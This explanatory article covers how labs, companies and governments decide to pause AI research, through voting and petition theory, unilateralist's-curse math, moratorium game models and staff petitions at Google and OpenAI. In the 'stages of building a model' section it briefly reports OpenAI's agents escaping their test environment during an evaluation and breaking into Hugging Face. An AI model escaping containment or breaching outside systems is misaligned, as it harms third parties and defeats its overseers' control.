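# How research groups decide to pause AI work: petitions, majority votes and consensus

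## What a research pause is and who can decide one

A research pause is a temporary stop to specific research. Researchers usually want one because they see a danger and need time to study it, build protections, or let other people have a say. Physicists, biologists and AI developers have tried to pause both single projects and whole fields. They have signed petitions, voted, talked until they agreed, and appealed to whoever was in charge.

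In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. By July 29 the count had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nobody stopped work by signing, and the signers did not ask anyone to stop. The halts that followed were company decisions. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got onto the internet without permission, and that Anthropic said in November it had put off training its next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the July signers, but he announced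 the delay as head of the company that had scheduled the training.

### Pauses, moratoriums and bans

Whoever calls a pause, or halt, expects the work to resume or at least leaves that open, whether or not they set an end date. A moratorium is a pause, requested or ordered, that covers a whole field or everyone in a jurisdiction. A single laboratory can pause its own work, but it can only call for a moratorium. A ban lasts until someone repeals it. In practice, a pause amounts to a ban if nobody can meet its conditions for restarting.

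The word "pause" also misleads when the speaker doesn't say what would stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay he announces Anthropic's delay. These positions are consistent because he rejects a pause in AI development as a whole but accepts a much smaller one, in one stage of one company's next model.

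A research pause has five parts: the work it covers, the people it binds, how long it lasts, the condition for restarting, and the person who checks.

How much a pause sets a group back depends largely on which work it covers. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale internal research during its delay, and Amodei acknowledged that this would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A pause may bind a team, a company, a field or a country, and outsiders who can do the same work may do it first. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

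The length of a pause is easy to confuse with the condition for restarting work. "At least six weeks" sets a minimum but no maximum, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The real condition is therefore that the company itself is satisfied. A condition such as "no training run can reach the internet" is narrower, and an outsider with access could test it.

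A pause also needs someone to check it, and this is the part most often missing. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The post acknowledges one indirect check, which is that Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even when outsiders review a company's systems, they may not verify all its claims. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

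### Five ways to decide

A hypothetical university chemistry laboratory has twelve members: a professor who runs it and eleven students, postdocs and technicians. Two of them have had headaches since the group began using a new solvent. Some members want to stop using it until an engineer has tested the fume hoods.

They could write a petition, a signed request to someone with the power to decide. Eight members sign a letter to the professor, and the solvent stays in use until she acts. If they pin the letter to the corridor noticeboard, it becomes an open letter, which is a petition made public. The professor may then have to answer to colleagues, though the choice is still hers. How much eight signatures mean depends on the denominator, the number of people who could have signed. Eight is most of a group of eleven but only 4% of a department of two hundred, and the silence of the other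 192 is hard to interpret because some disagree, some are afraid and some never saw the letter. About the same share of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed the July 2026 statement on the evening of its publication. thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced Andrew Trask's tally of 1,095 signatures from the three companies, compared with 26,259 employees listed on LinkedIn.

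A research group could decide by majority vote, in which more than half of those voting must agree. If nine members of a group of twelve vote and five choose to stop, the work stops, even though those five are a minority of the group. This only works if the professor has agreed beforehand to accept the result. Otherwise the vote is a request, like a petition, though it also shows how many voters didn't support a pause.

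They could also seek consensus, which means discussing the decision until no serious objection remains. This doesn't require unanimity. Suppose a postdoc with a half-finished experiment objects to a stop, and the others find her a fume hood in another building. She still blames the headaches on the coffee, but the group has consensus because she no longer opposes the stop. Somebody has to judge which objections are serious, which gives whoever chairs the meeting some informal power.

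The university's safety officer can close the hoods even if all twelve members want to carry on. This is a veto, the power of one person or body to stop work that others want to continue. It does not allow her to make the members use the solvent once she has reopened the hoods.

The last of the five ways is an executive decision. The professor, who has authority over the work, announces that no one may use the solvent from Monday, whether or not she has consulted the group. This is the quickest way to decide, and she can reverse the decision just as quickly.

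Defection means carrying on with work that others have agreed to stop. For example, a student with a deadline could still use the solvent while alone in the building at night. Members who want the halt also have informal leverage. If six of them tell the professor they will move to another group unless the solvent goes, and she believes them, they have made an exit threat. This gives them influence even though they have no authority over the solvent, because she cannot run the laboratory without them.

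### The stages of building a model

An AI company has several kinds of work it could pause. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, developers give the model tasks and reward it for completing them. In evaluation, testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, sometimes by setting it dangerous tasks such as breaking into computers. Staff may meanwhile run the model for their own work, including research on its successor; engineers call running a finished model "inference". In a release, the company gives customers access to the model.

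A company can pause each of these separately. Anthropic delayed pre-training. OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. On October 1 it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference, according to the company, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A pause can also cover only some uses of a model. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait during which it will not use a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research falls into each category.

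The stage at which work stops matters because a late stop doesn't prevent harm at earlier stages. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a security evaluation its AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models running the agents included one that OpenAI had not released, so someone who could only block releases could not have prevented the break-in.

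### Who holds authority in an AI company

Staff formally have very little say in whether AI work continues. In September 2026 some were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to six people cited in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). This is a form of petitioning, whether or not they signed a document. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a special class of Anthropic shares that gives employees votes on limited matters. The number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, rather than being one per person, according to thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

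Research leads, such as chief scientists and heads of teams, have more say because they plan the experiments and divide up the computing power. Several signed the July statement, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The signers say they petitioned a government because each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A chief scientist may be able to hold back a training run at their own company but has no say over a rival's. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, which has no veto. It assesses risks and, according to OpenAI (2025), makes recommendations to leadership.

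The chief executive can order a halt across the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The board of directors can normally replace the chief executive, so at the two companies it matters who chooses the directors. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI had earlier described a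 milder power, saying that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this testimony but doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, the group found no public sign of dedicated oversight staff, and as of September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. Much of this criticism rests on what OpenAI has not published, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI is secretive than that the committee is inactive. Still, the committee can veto only what it hears about, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told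 it of the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic's arrangement is more indirect. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors and can remove the ones it elected, but it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A trustee who wanted to stop a training run would have to work through the directors, and they would have to go through Amodei.

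Investors have less formal power at OpenAI and Anthropic than at most companies. Members of the public who buy Anthropic shares get one vote per share, and the founders can outvote all of them combined. Investors' money can still influence a decision, but the rules for directors differ between the two companies. On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's board must balance those interests against the company's mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

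Unlike any of these people, a government can bind every company in its territory. Officials have other powers too. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. She used that role to obtain the commitments about the committee, but she did not order a halt. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Existing law can also hinder a pause. Two people told The Irish Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause.

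### Support, authority and holding

Any attempt at a pause therefore raises the questions of who supported the halt and out of how many, who could order it, and what kept it in place. In the chemistry laboratory, the answers might be eight members out of eleven, the professor, and a lock on the cupboard. An inspector's visits, the threat of losing a grant, or a shared belief that the solvent was causing the headaches could have kept the halt in place instead of the lock. Widespread support can make a halt easier to keep, because fewer people want to break it, but it does not replace the professor's order. Her order does not apply to the group down the hall that uses the same solvent.

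## How the decision rule changes the outcome

Suppose that five research teams, all wanting only what is best for everyone, could each carry out the same harmful project. Each team independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any team may go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 67.2%, because the chance that all five judge correctly is only 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. If the teams take a majority vote, the project goes ahead only if at least three are wrong, which has a probability of 5.8%. If all five must approve, the probability falls to 0.03%.

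### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. In 1939, for example, one group of physicists refused to withhold its results on nuclear fission, which ended the secrecy that others were willing to keep.

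In one model, N agents who are neither selfish nor biased towards action each estimate the value of a project. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. A single agent makes this mistake 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one proceeds is about 50%.

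Suppose instead that the project is beneficial and each of the five teams has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If any team can proceed alone, the project is blocked only 0.03% of the time, but if all five must approve, it is blocked 67.2% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors call this spoiling, and one of their examples is the veto held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Giving more people a veto over research makes both dangerous and useful work less likely.

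A team that can't consult the others can still correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it ask what the project is probably worth if every other team is less optimistic, because its own choice only makes a difference in that case. In one version of their model, if only one team can act, it should proceed whenever its estimate of the project's value is above zero. If there are two teams, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this calculation, so they also propose simpler norms. Teams could hold a majority vote and obey it, or, if they can't communicate, each could act only if it believes a majority would approve.

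It isn't obvious who should get a vote. If only people able to do the work can vote, the vote excludes those who never developed the ability because they thought the work was dangerous, which makes a decision to go ahead more likely. It also excludes everyone else the work might harm. On the other hand, Bostrom and his co-authors ask whether a country that intends to proceed whatever the result should have a say in what the others do.

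The main objection is that, historically, many advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries, and whistleblowers often act against the judgement of their peers. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting their deference. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats their discussion as a concession that history doesn't support the principle.

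In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who forwards a doubtful drug candidate does little harm, because many stages of testing follow. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such safeguards, and he places future AI in all three categories. People can still disagree about whether a particular safeguard works.

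### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures for the five teams hold only if the teams' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they are either all correct or all wrong. The harmful project then goes ahead 20% of the time whether one team decides, a majority decides or all five must agree.

Real groups are probably somewhere in between. If the teams rely on a shared test half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance that at least one proceeds falls from 67.2% to 43.6%, while the chance that a majority wrongly approves rises from 5.8% to 12.9%. Shared errors therefore reduce both the danger of unilateral action and the benefit of voting.

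The case for majority voting usually rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to majority votes between two options when voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 94.2% of the time, and among eleven, 98.8%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than any one member alone.

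Dietrich and Spiekermann add in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that the theorem applies only to questions with an objectively correct answer. One such question is whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But whether a small chance of disaster is worth a large chance of new medicines depends partly on what people value, and adding voters doesn't make the majority more accurate about that.

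Dietrich and Spiekermann see a tension between competence and independence. Engineers who share test results and argue about them may each judge better, but they are then more likely to make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but reject the claim that very large groups become infallible. A vote of a thousand colleagues who have all read the same internal report may contain little more information than the report itself.

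### Why half is a poor threshold

Even an accurate vote may use the wrong cut-off. Let L be the cost of wrongly continuing and B the cost of needlessly pausing. If the probability of harm is q, continuing has an expected cost of qL and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − q)B. Pausing is cheaper when qL is greater than (1 − q)B, which means when

q > B / (B + L).

A 50% probability of harm is the right threshold for pausing only if continuing harmful work and pausing safe work are equally bad. If continuing harmful work is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and a group that waits for 50% will take many risks it should have avoided.

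A group can't apply this rule by pausing whenever 10% of its members object, because the share of members who object is not the probability of harm. Suppose all five teams think there is a 15% chance of harm. None of them would vote that the project will probably be harmful, but with the same beliefs, all five should vote to pause if L is nine times B.

To turn votes into a probability, a group needs to know how reliable the voters are, how often they make the same errors and how common harmful projects are. Suppose half of projects are harmful and each team independently gives the right answer 80% of the time. If two of five teams judge a project harmful, there is a 20% chance that it is, and the group should pause even though most teams think it safe. If only one in ten projects is harmful, the same votes give a 2.7% chance, and the group should continue.

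The table shows how often each rule produces the wrong decision when the teams judge independently. The last column gives the average loss per project, in units of B, if half of all projects are harmful and L is nine times B.

| Objections needed to stop the project | Harmful project proceeds | Beneficial project blocked | Average cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five (any team may proceed) | 67.2% | 0.03% | 3.03 |
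| Four | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.19 |
| Three (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.29 |
| Two | 0.7% | 26.3% | 0.16 |
| One (all must approve) | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0.34 |

Pausing work when two teams object works best here. Giving every team a veto leads to slightly worse results than a majority vote because it blocks so many good projects.

The formula is hard to apply because people disagree about L and B. Someone who includes human extinction in L can make it so large that almost any risk justifies a pause, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases can make B very large too. As written, the formula also applies only if pausing prevents all of the harm. If other groups would continue and a pause would prevent only a third of the expected loss, L falls to a third of its value and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

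### Why signatures come in a rush or not at all

A petition differs from a vote because people can often see who has signed before they decide. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices of this kind, including strikes and voting, though his main example was a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. This threshold depends on what the person expects to gain and lose by joining. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because being one of a few strikers is riskier for them.

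In a group of 100 employees, one might sign a petition without waiting for anyone, another after seeing one signature, another after two, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first signature then prompts the second, the second prompts the third, and eventually all 100 employees sign. But if the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the petition would stop at one signature, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two.

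The two groups hold almost identical views, but an outsider would see a united workforce in one and a lone eccentric in the other. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. Large counts can mislead as well as small ones, because some of the 100 may have joined only when staying out became awkward.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone to join. For every whole number k from 0 to 99, more than k people must have a threshold of k or less. The altered group fails this condition at k = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

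They also found that the result is less fragile if people are a little unpredictable. In Granovetter's model, nobody signs before their threshold is reached. In one of their simulations, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, and most of the sensitivity to small differences between groups disappeared. Someone with a threshold of 2 might sign after seeing only one name, which restarts the chain. The effect was stronger in larger groups. A petition among thousands of employees is therefore less likely than the one in Granovetter's example to fail because one person is missing, although it can still stall if many people are waiting for the same number of signatures.

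Organisers can get past a gap in the thresholds with conditional pledges. Each employee privately tells a trusted collector, "I will sign if at least this many others do", and the collector publishes nothing until enough pledges can be met at the same time. In the altered group, all 100 can be met, because each person would be signing alongside 99 others. The organisers could also promise to publish the petition once it has three names. The employee with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 can then sign together, and the other 97 follow in order. A target of two names would fail because the employees with threshold 2 each need two others to sign.

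Pledges solve a problem of timing, but they can't persuade anyone who would refuse to sign regardless of what others did. Signers must also trust the collector, who could leak their names if the drive failed. A pledge to sign is easier to keep than a pledge to stop working, because a signer has nothing more to do once the names are public, while someone who has promised to stop can quietly start again.

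The effect of secret signing depends on what stays secret. If organisers hide the names but show a running total, employees who feared being singled out become more willing to sign, but those waiting to see whether the petition will succeed still wait. Readers can't see whether senior researchers signed, and somebody has to confirm that the signers are real employees.

A secret ballot also hides the total until the end, so nobody can follow anyone else. Suppose 60 of the 100 employees privately want a halt and vote accordingly. The ballot records 60 votes for a halt in either version of the group, while an open petition might have collected 1 signature or 100. A ballot therefore measures opinion better, but it can't build momentum by showing cautious people that others agree with them.

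### When a moratorium serves rival states

Rival governments face a similar problem, since each may be willing to pause only if the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state chooses to race or to pause. If the AI stays under control, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both suffer a loss of C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if that state wins, there is a risk r that its system escapes control. The preprint sets r at 15%.

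If the other state is pausing, the state that is behind does better by pausing as well when

C ≥ (W / r) × P × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1.

P is the leading state's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would take. The leading state's condition uses 1 − P instead of P, so it is easier to meet. A moratorium is therefore in both states' interest once the trailing state's condition holds.

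For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% but creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. Under the formula, each state prefers to keep a mutual pause if losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the other state is racing, the threshold for pausing rises to about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

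A lead makes agreement harder for the state that is behind. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both pause, it will keep to a mutual pause once C reaches 0.4, but its rival will do so only once C reaches 2.8. With a larger lead, in some cases the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the rival races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage or when there is more technical uncertainty.

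Roussel and colleagues wrote the preprint partly to show that racing need not be in a state's interest. They do show this, but their numbers depend heavily on assumptions. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for the evenly matched states rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also assumes that pausing has no drawback of its own and that a state that pauses can still win, with no risk of disaster. The model's pause is therefore closer to perfectly safe development than to a halt, which favours the moratorium.

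The model makes other simplifications, which its authors acknowledge. It has only two states, each makes a single choice, and domestic politics plays no part. They expect that more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits. This evidence shows growing concern, but a worried government can still value C below the threshold. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

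### How long rivals could keep a pause going

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the separate question of whether a pause can last, taking into account secret cheating and paid monitoring. In its scenario, two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and one is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns partly from the leader's advances and has less to copy as it gets closer.

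However, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with. The time needed to catch up falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country's AI has visibly improved. The other country has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the rival that keeps pausing gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by cheating. With monitoring, if inspectors catch a cheating country in time, it gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m per month and the rival has w months to respond, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating no longer gives a higher expected payoff than pausing when m is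 at least 0.383/w.

Monitoring must also be worth its cost. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and monitoring at a rate of m findings per month costs 27m, so neither country will pay for a rate above about 0.056. The minimum rate needed to deter cheating reaches that limit when the response time is 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9 in Gan's main example. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

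The date moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | 10.9 |
| The trailing country has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |

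The model stops applying at 31.8, because by then the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. The result for equal computing power suggests that the closest rivals, who may have the most to fear from each other, would also find a pause hardest to keep. Cheaper monitoring could make even an agreement between them possible at the start.

Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for a real treaty. A more reliable finding is that a pause becomes harder to protect if computing power keeps growing. By the same reasoning, an agreement that also limited new chips would last longer.

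Some of the assumptions favour the agreement. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both countries believe the inspectors' findings. In the main example, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable would still let a country that cheated anyway succeed 68% of the time.

Another assumption is that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In the main example, a trailing country that cheated from the start would temporarily overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, that cheating would achieve little.

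The payoffs also reflect milder risks than the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model, where unrestrained development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made a race more survivable. Under these risks, the pause is sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even when the model allows cooperation, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so two governments that expected each other to cheat could still end up racing.

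## Staff petitions at Google, OpenAI and Meta

In four petitions between 2018 and 2026, staff at Google, OpenAI and Meta tried to persuade or force company leaders to change a decision. Two opposed military contracts, one demanded the return of a dismissed chief executive, and one objected to software that recorded employees' work. None asked for a pause in building more capable AI, but they show how executives and directors respond when the people who build AI sign a demand.

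### Google and Project Maven, 2018

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017. Google supplied AI that analysed video from surveillance drones, and the analysis informed the choice of targets, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

In early April 2018, the New York Times published a letter from Google employees to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and demanded that the company cancel its part in Maven. They also demanded that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". More than 3,100 employees had signed by April 4, according to The Washington Times (2018). eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) noted that dozens of them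 were senior engineers.

The petition later reached nearly 4,000 signatures, and in May about a dozen employees resigned, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Academics outside the company published an open letter in support of the staff. Peter Asaro helped publish it, and the sociologist Antonio Casilli was among its first signers.

Google's management then decided not to renew the contract. On June 7 the company published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military (Casilli, 2018, *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its*). The staff had therefore won most of their first demand and part of their second.

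Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees that spring, so the 4,000 who signed were slightly under 5% of the staff. The dozen who resigned were about one in 7,000. Google could clearly have run without the people who left, and probably without many of those who only signed. Some of the senior engineers may have been hard to replace, but they had not jointly threatened to leave.

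Publicity probably mattered more. The staff warned that Maven would "irreparably damage" Google's image, which became more plausible once the letter was in a national newspaper. Google also had little money to lose, since the contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web. Nolan calls the military relationship lucrative, and a first contract can lead to larger ones, so Google may have given up more than that. Still, 5% of staff may have been enough because the company had so little to lose by agreeing.

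Google let the Maven contract run out instead of cancelling it. This did not require the company to halt research, and it remained free to develop the same kind of image analysis for other customers. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over the Pentagon work, so Google's withdrawal did not reduce the danger of using the technology in war.

In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both commitments on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. He cited global competition for leadership in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The 2018 petition that had persuaded Google to adopt a policy gave staff no say in whether the company kept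 it.

### Google and the classified contract, 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

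Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to keep Google from accepting the same terms. He had started in January by opposing Google's sales to the Department of Homeland Security, and he decided against a conventional petition because the company had already ignored a large one on that subject. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might listen if ten people it could hardly replace were ready to go, and that one might be enough if it was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

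Turner still wrote a petition, but he addressed it to Dean. He posted about the Pentagon's demands in an internal channel in late February, noted which of more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and approached them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a request that Dean do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Turner wanted Dean to know that staff would back him if he used his influence.

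Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner, according to his account in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026).

Turner tried to get a vote outside Google. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, said at one of its conferences that the association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. By Turner's account, Russell was to sign for the association if two-thirds agreed, and otherwise in his own name. The poll never took place and no statement appeared. The association's director gave as one reason that it could not act before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, although Google did not sign for another two months.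 Turner acknowledges that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations, but Russell made his remarks about a poll on stage.

On April 27, a larger group of employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified military work. More than 600 signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). They wanted a complete refusal because they would be unable to see how the military used Google's models on classified networks, or to stop a particular use.

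Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person cited in Bloomberg Law's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter came too late to have much influence on the negotiations, which many employees did not know about. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 that night from a group chat, because Google had not announced it internally.

The terms gave the petition's signers almost nothing they had asked for. The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google can't veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Under the contract, the system is "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight,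 but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that about 1,000 people had signed the letter by early May. That would have been 1.2% of Alphabet's workforce in 2018, and the company has grown considerably since. The researcher also said that some colleagues had never heard of the letter, so the share is not a good measure of opinion.

This was partly a result of changes Google made after Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over the project, said the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees who might sign if they saw colleagues doing so, as in Granovetter's threshold model, now had fewer places to see others sign. Nolan also thought layoffs across the industry had made staff less willing to organise.

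The larger change was that Google had more to lose by agreeing to the petition. Agreements of this kind were worth up to $200 million each, according to a Reuters report that IBTimes UK cites, many times the value of the Maven contract. The government's treatment of Anthropic had shown that it might punish a refusal. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so Google could also argue that its refusal would not keep AI off classified networks.

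On February 11, 2026, Google told the government that it would take no further part in a military drone-swarm programme. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg reviewed. If the review was the real reason, a few people with a formal role in approving projects had more effect than 1,000 petition signatures. The programme may also have been easier to leave than a general agreement with the Pentagon.

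Several employees later resigned over the contract, which remained in place. Turner left in June. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal, then resigned in October. DeepMind staff in London also sought union recognition.

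### OpenAI's staff against its board, 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and within two days replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

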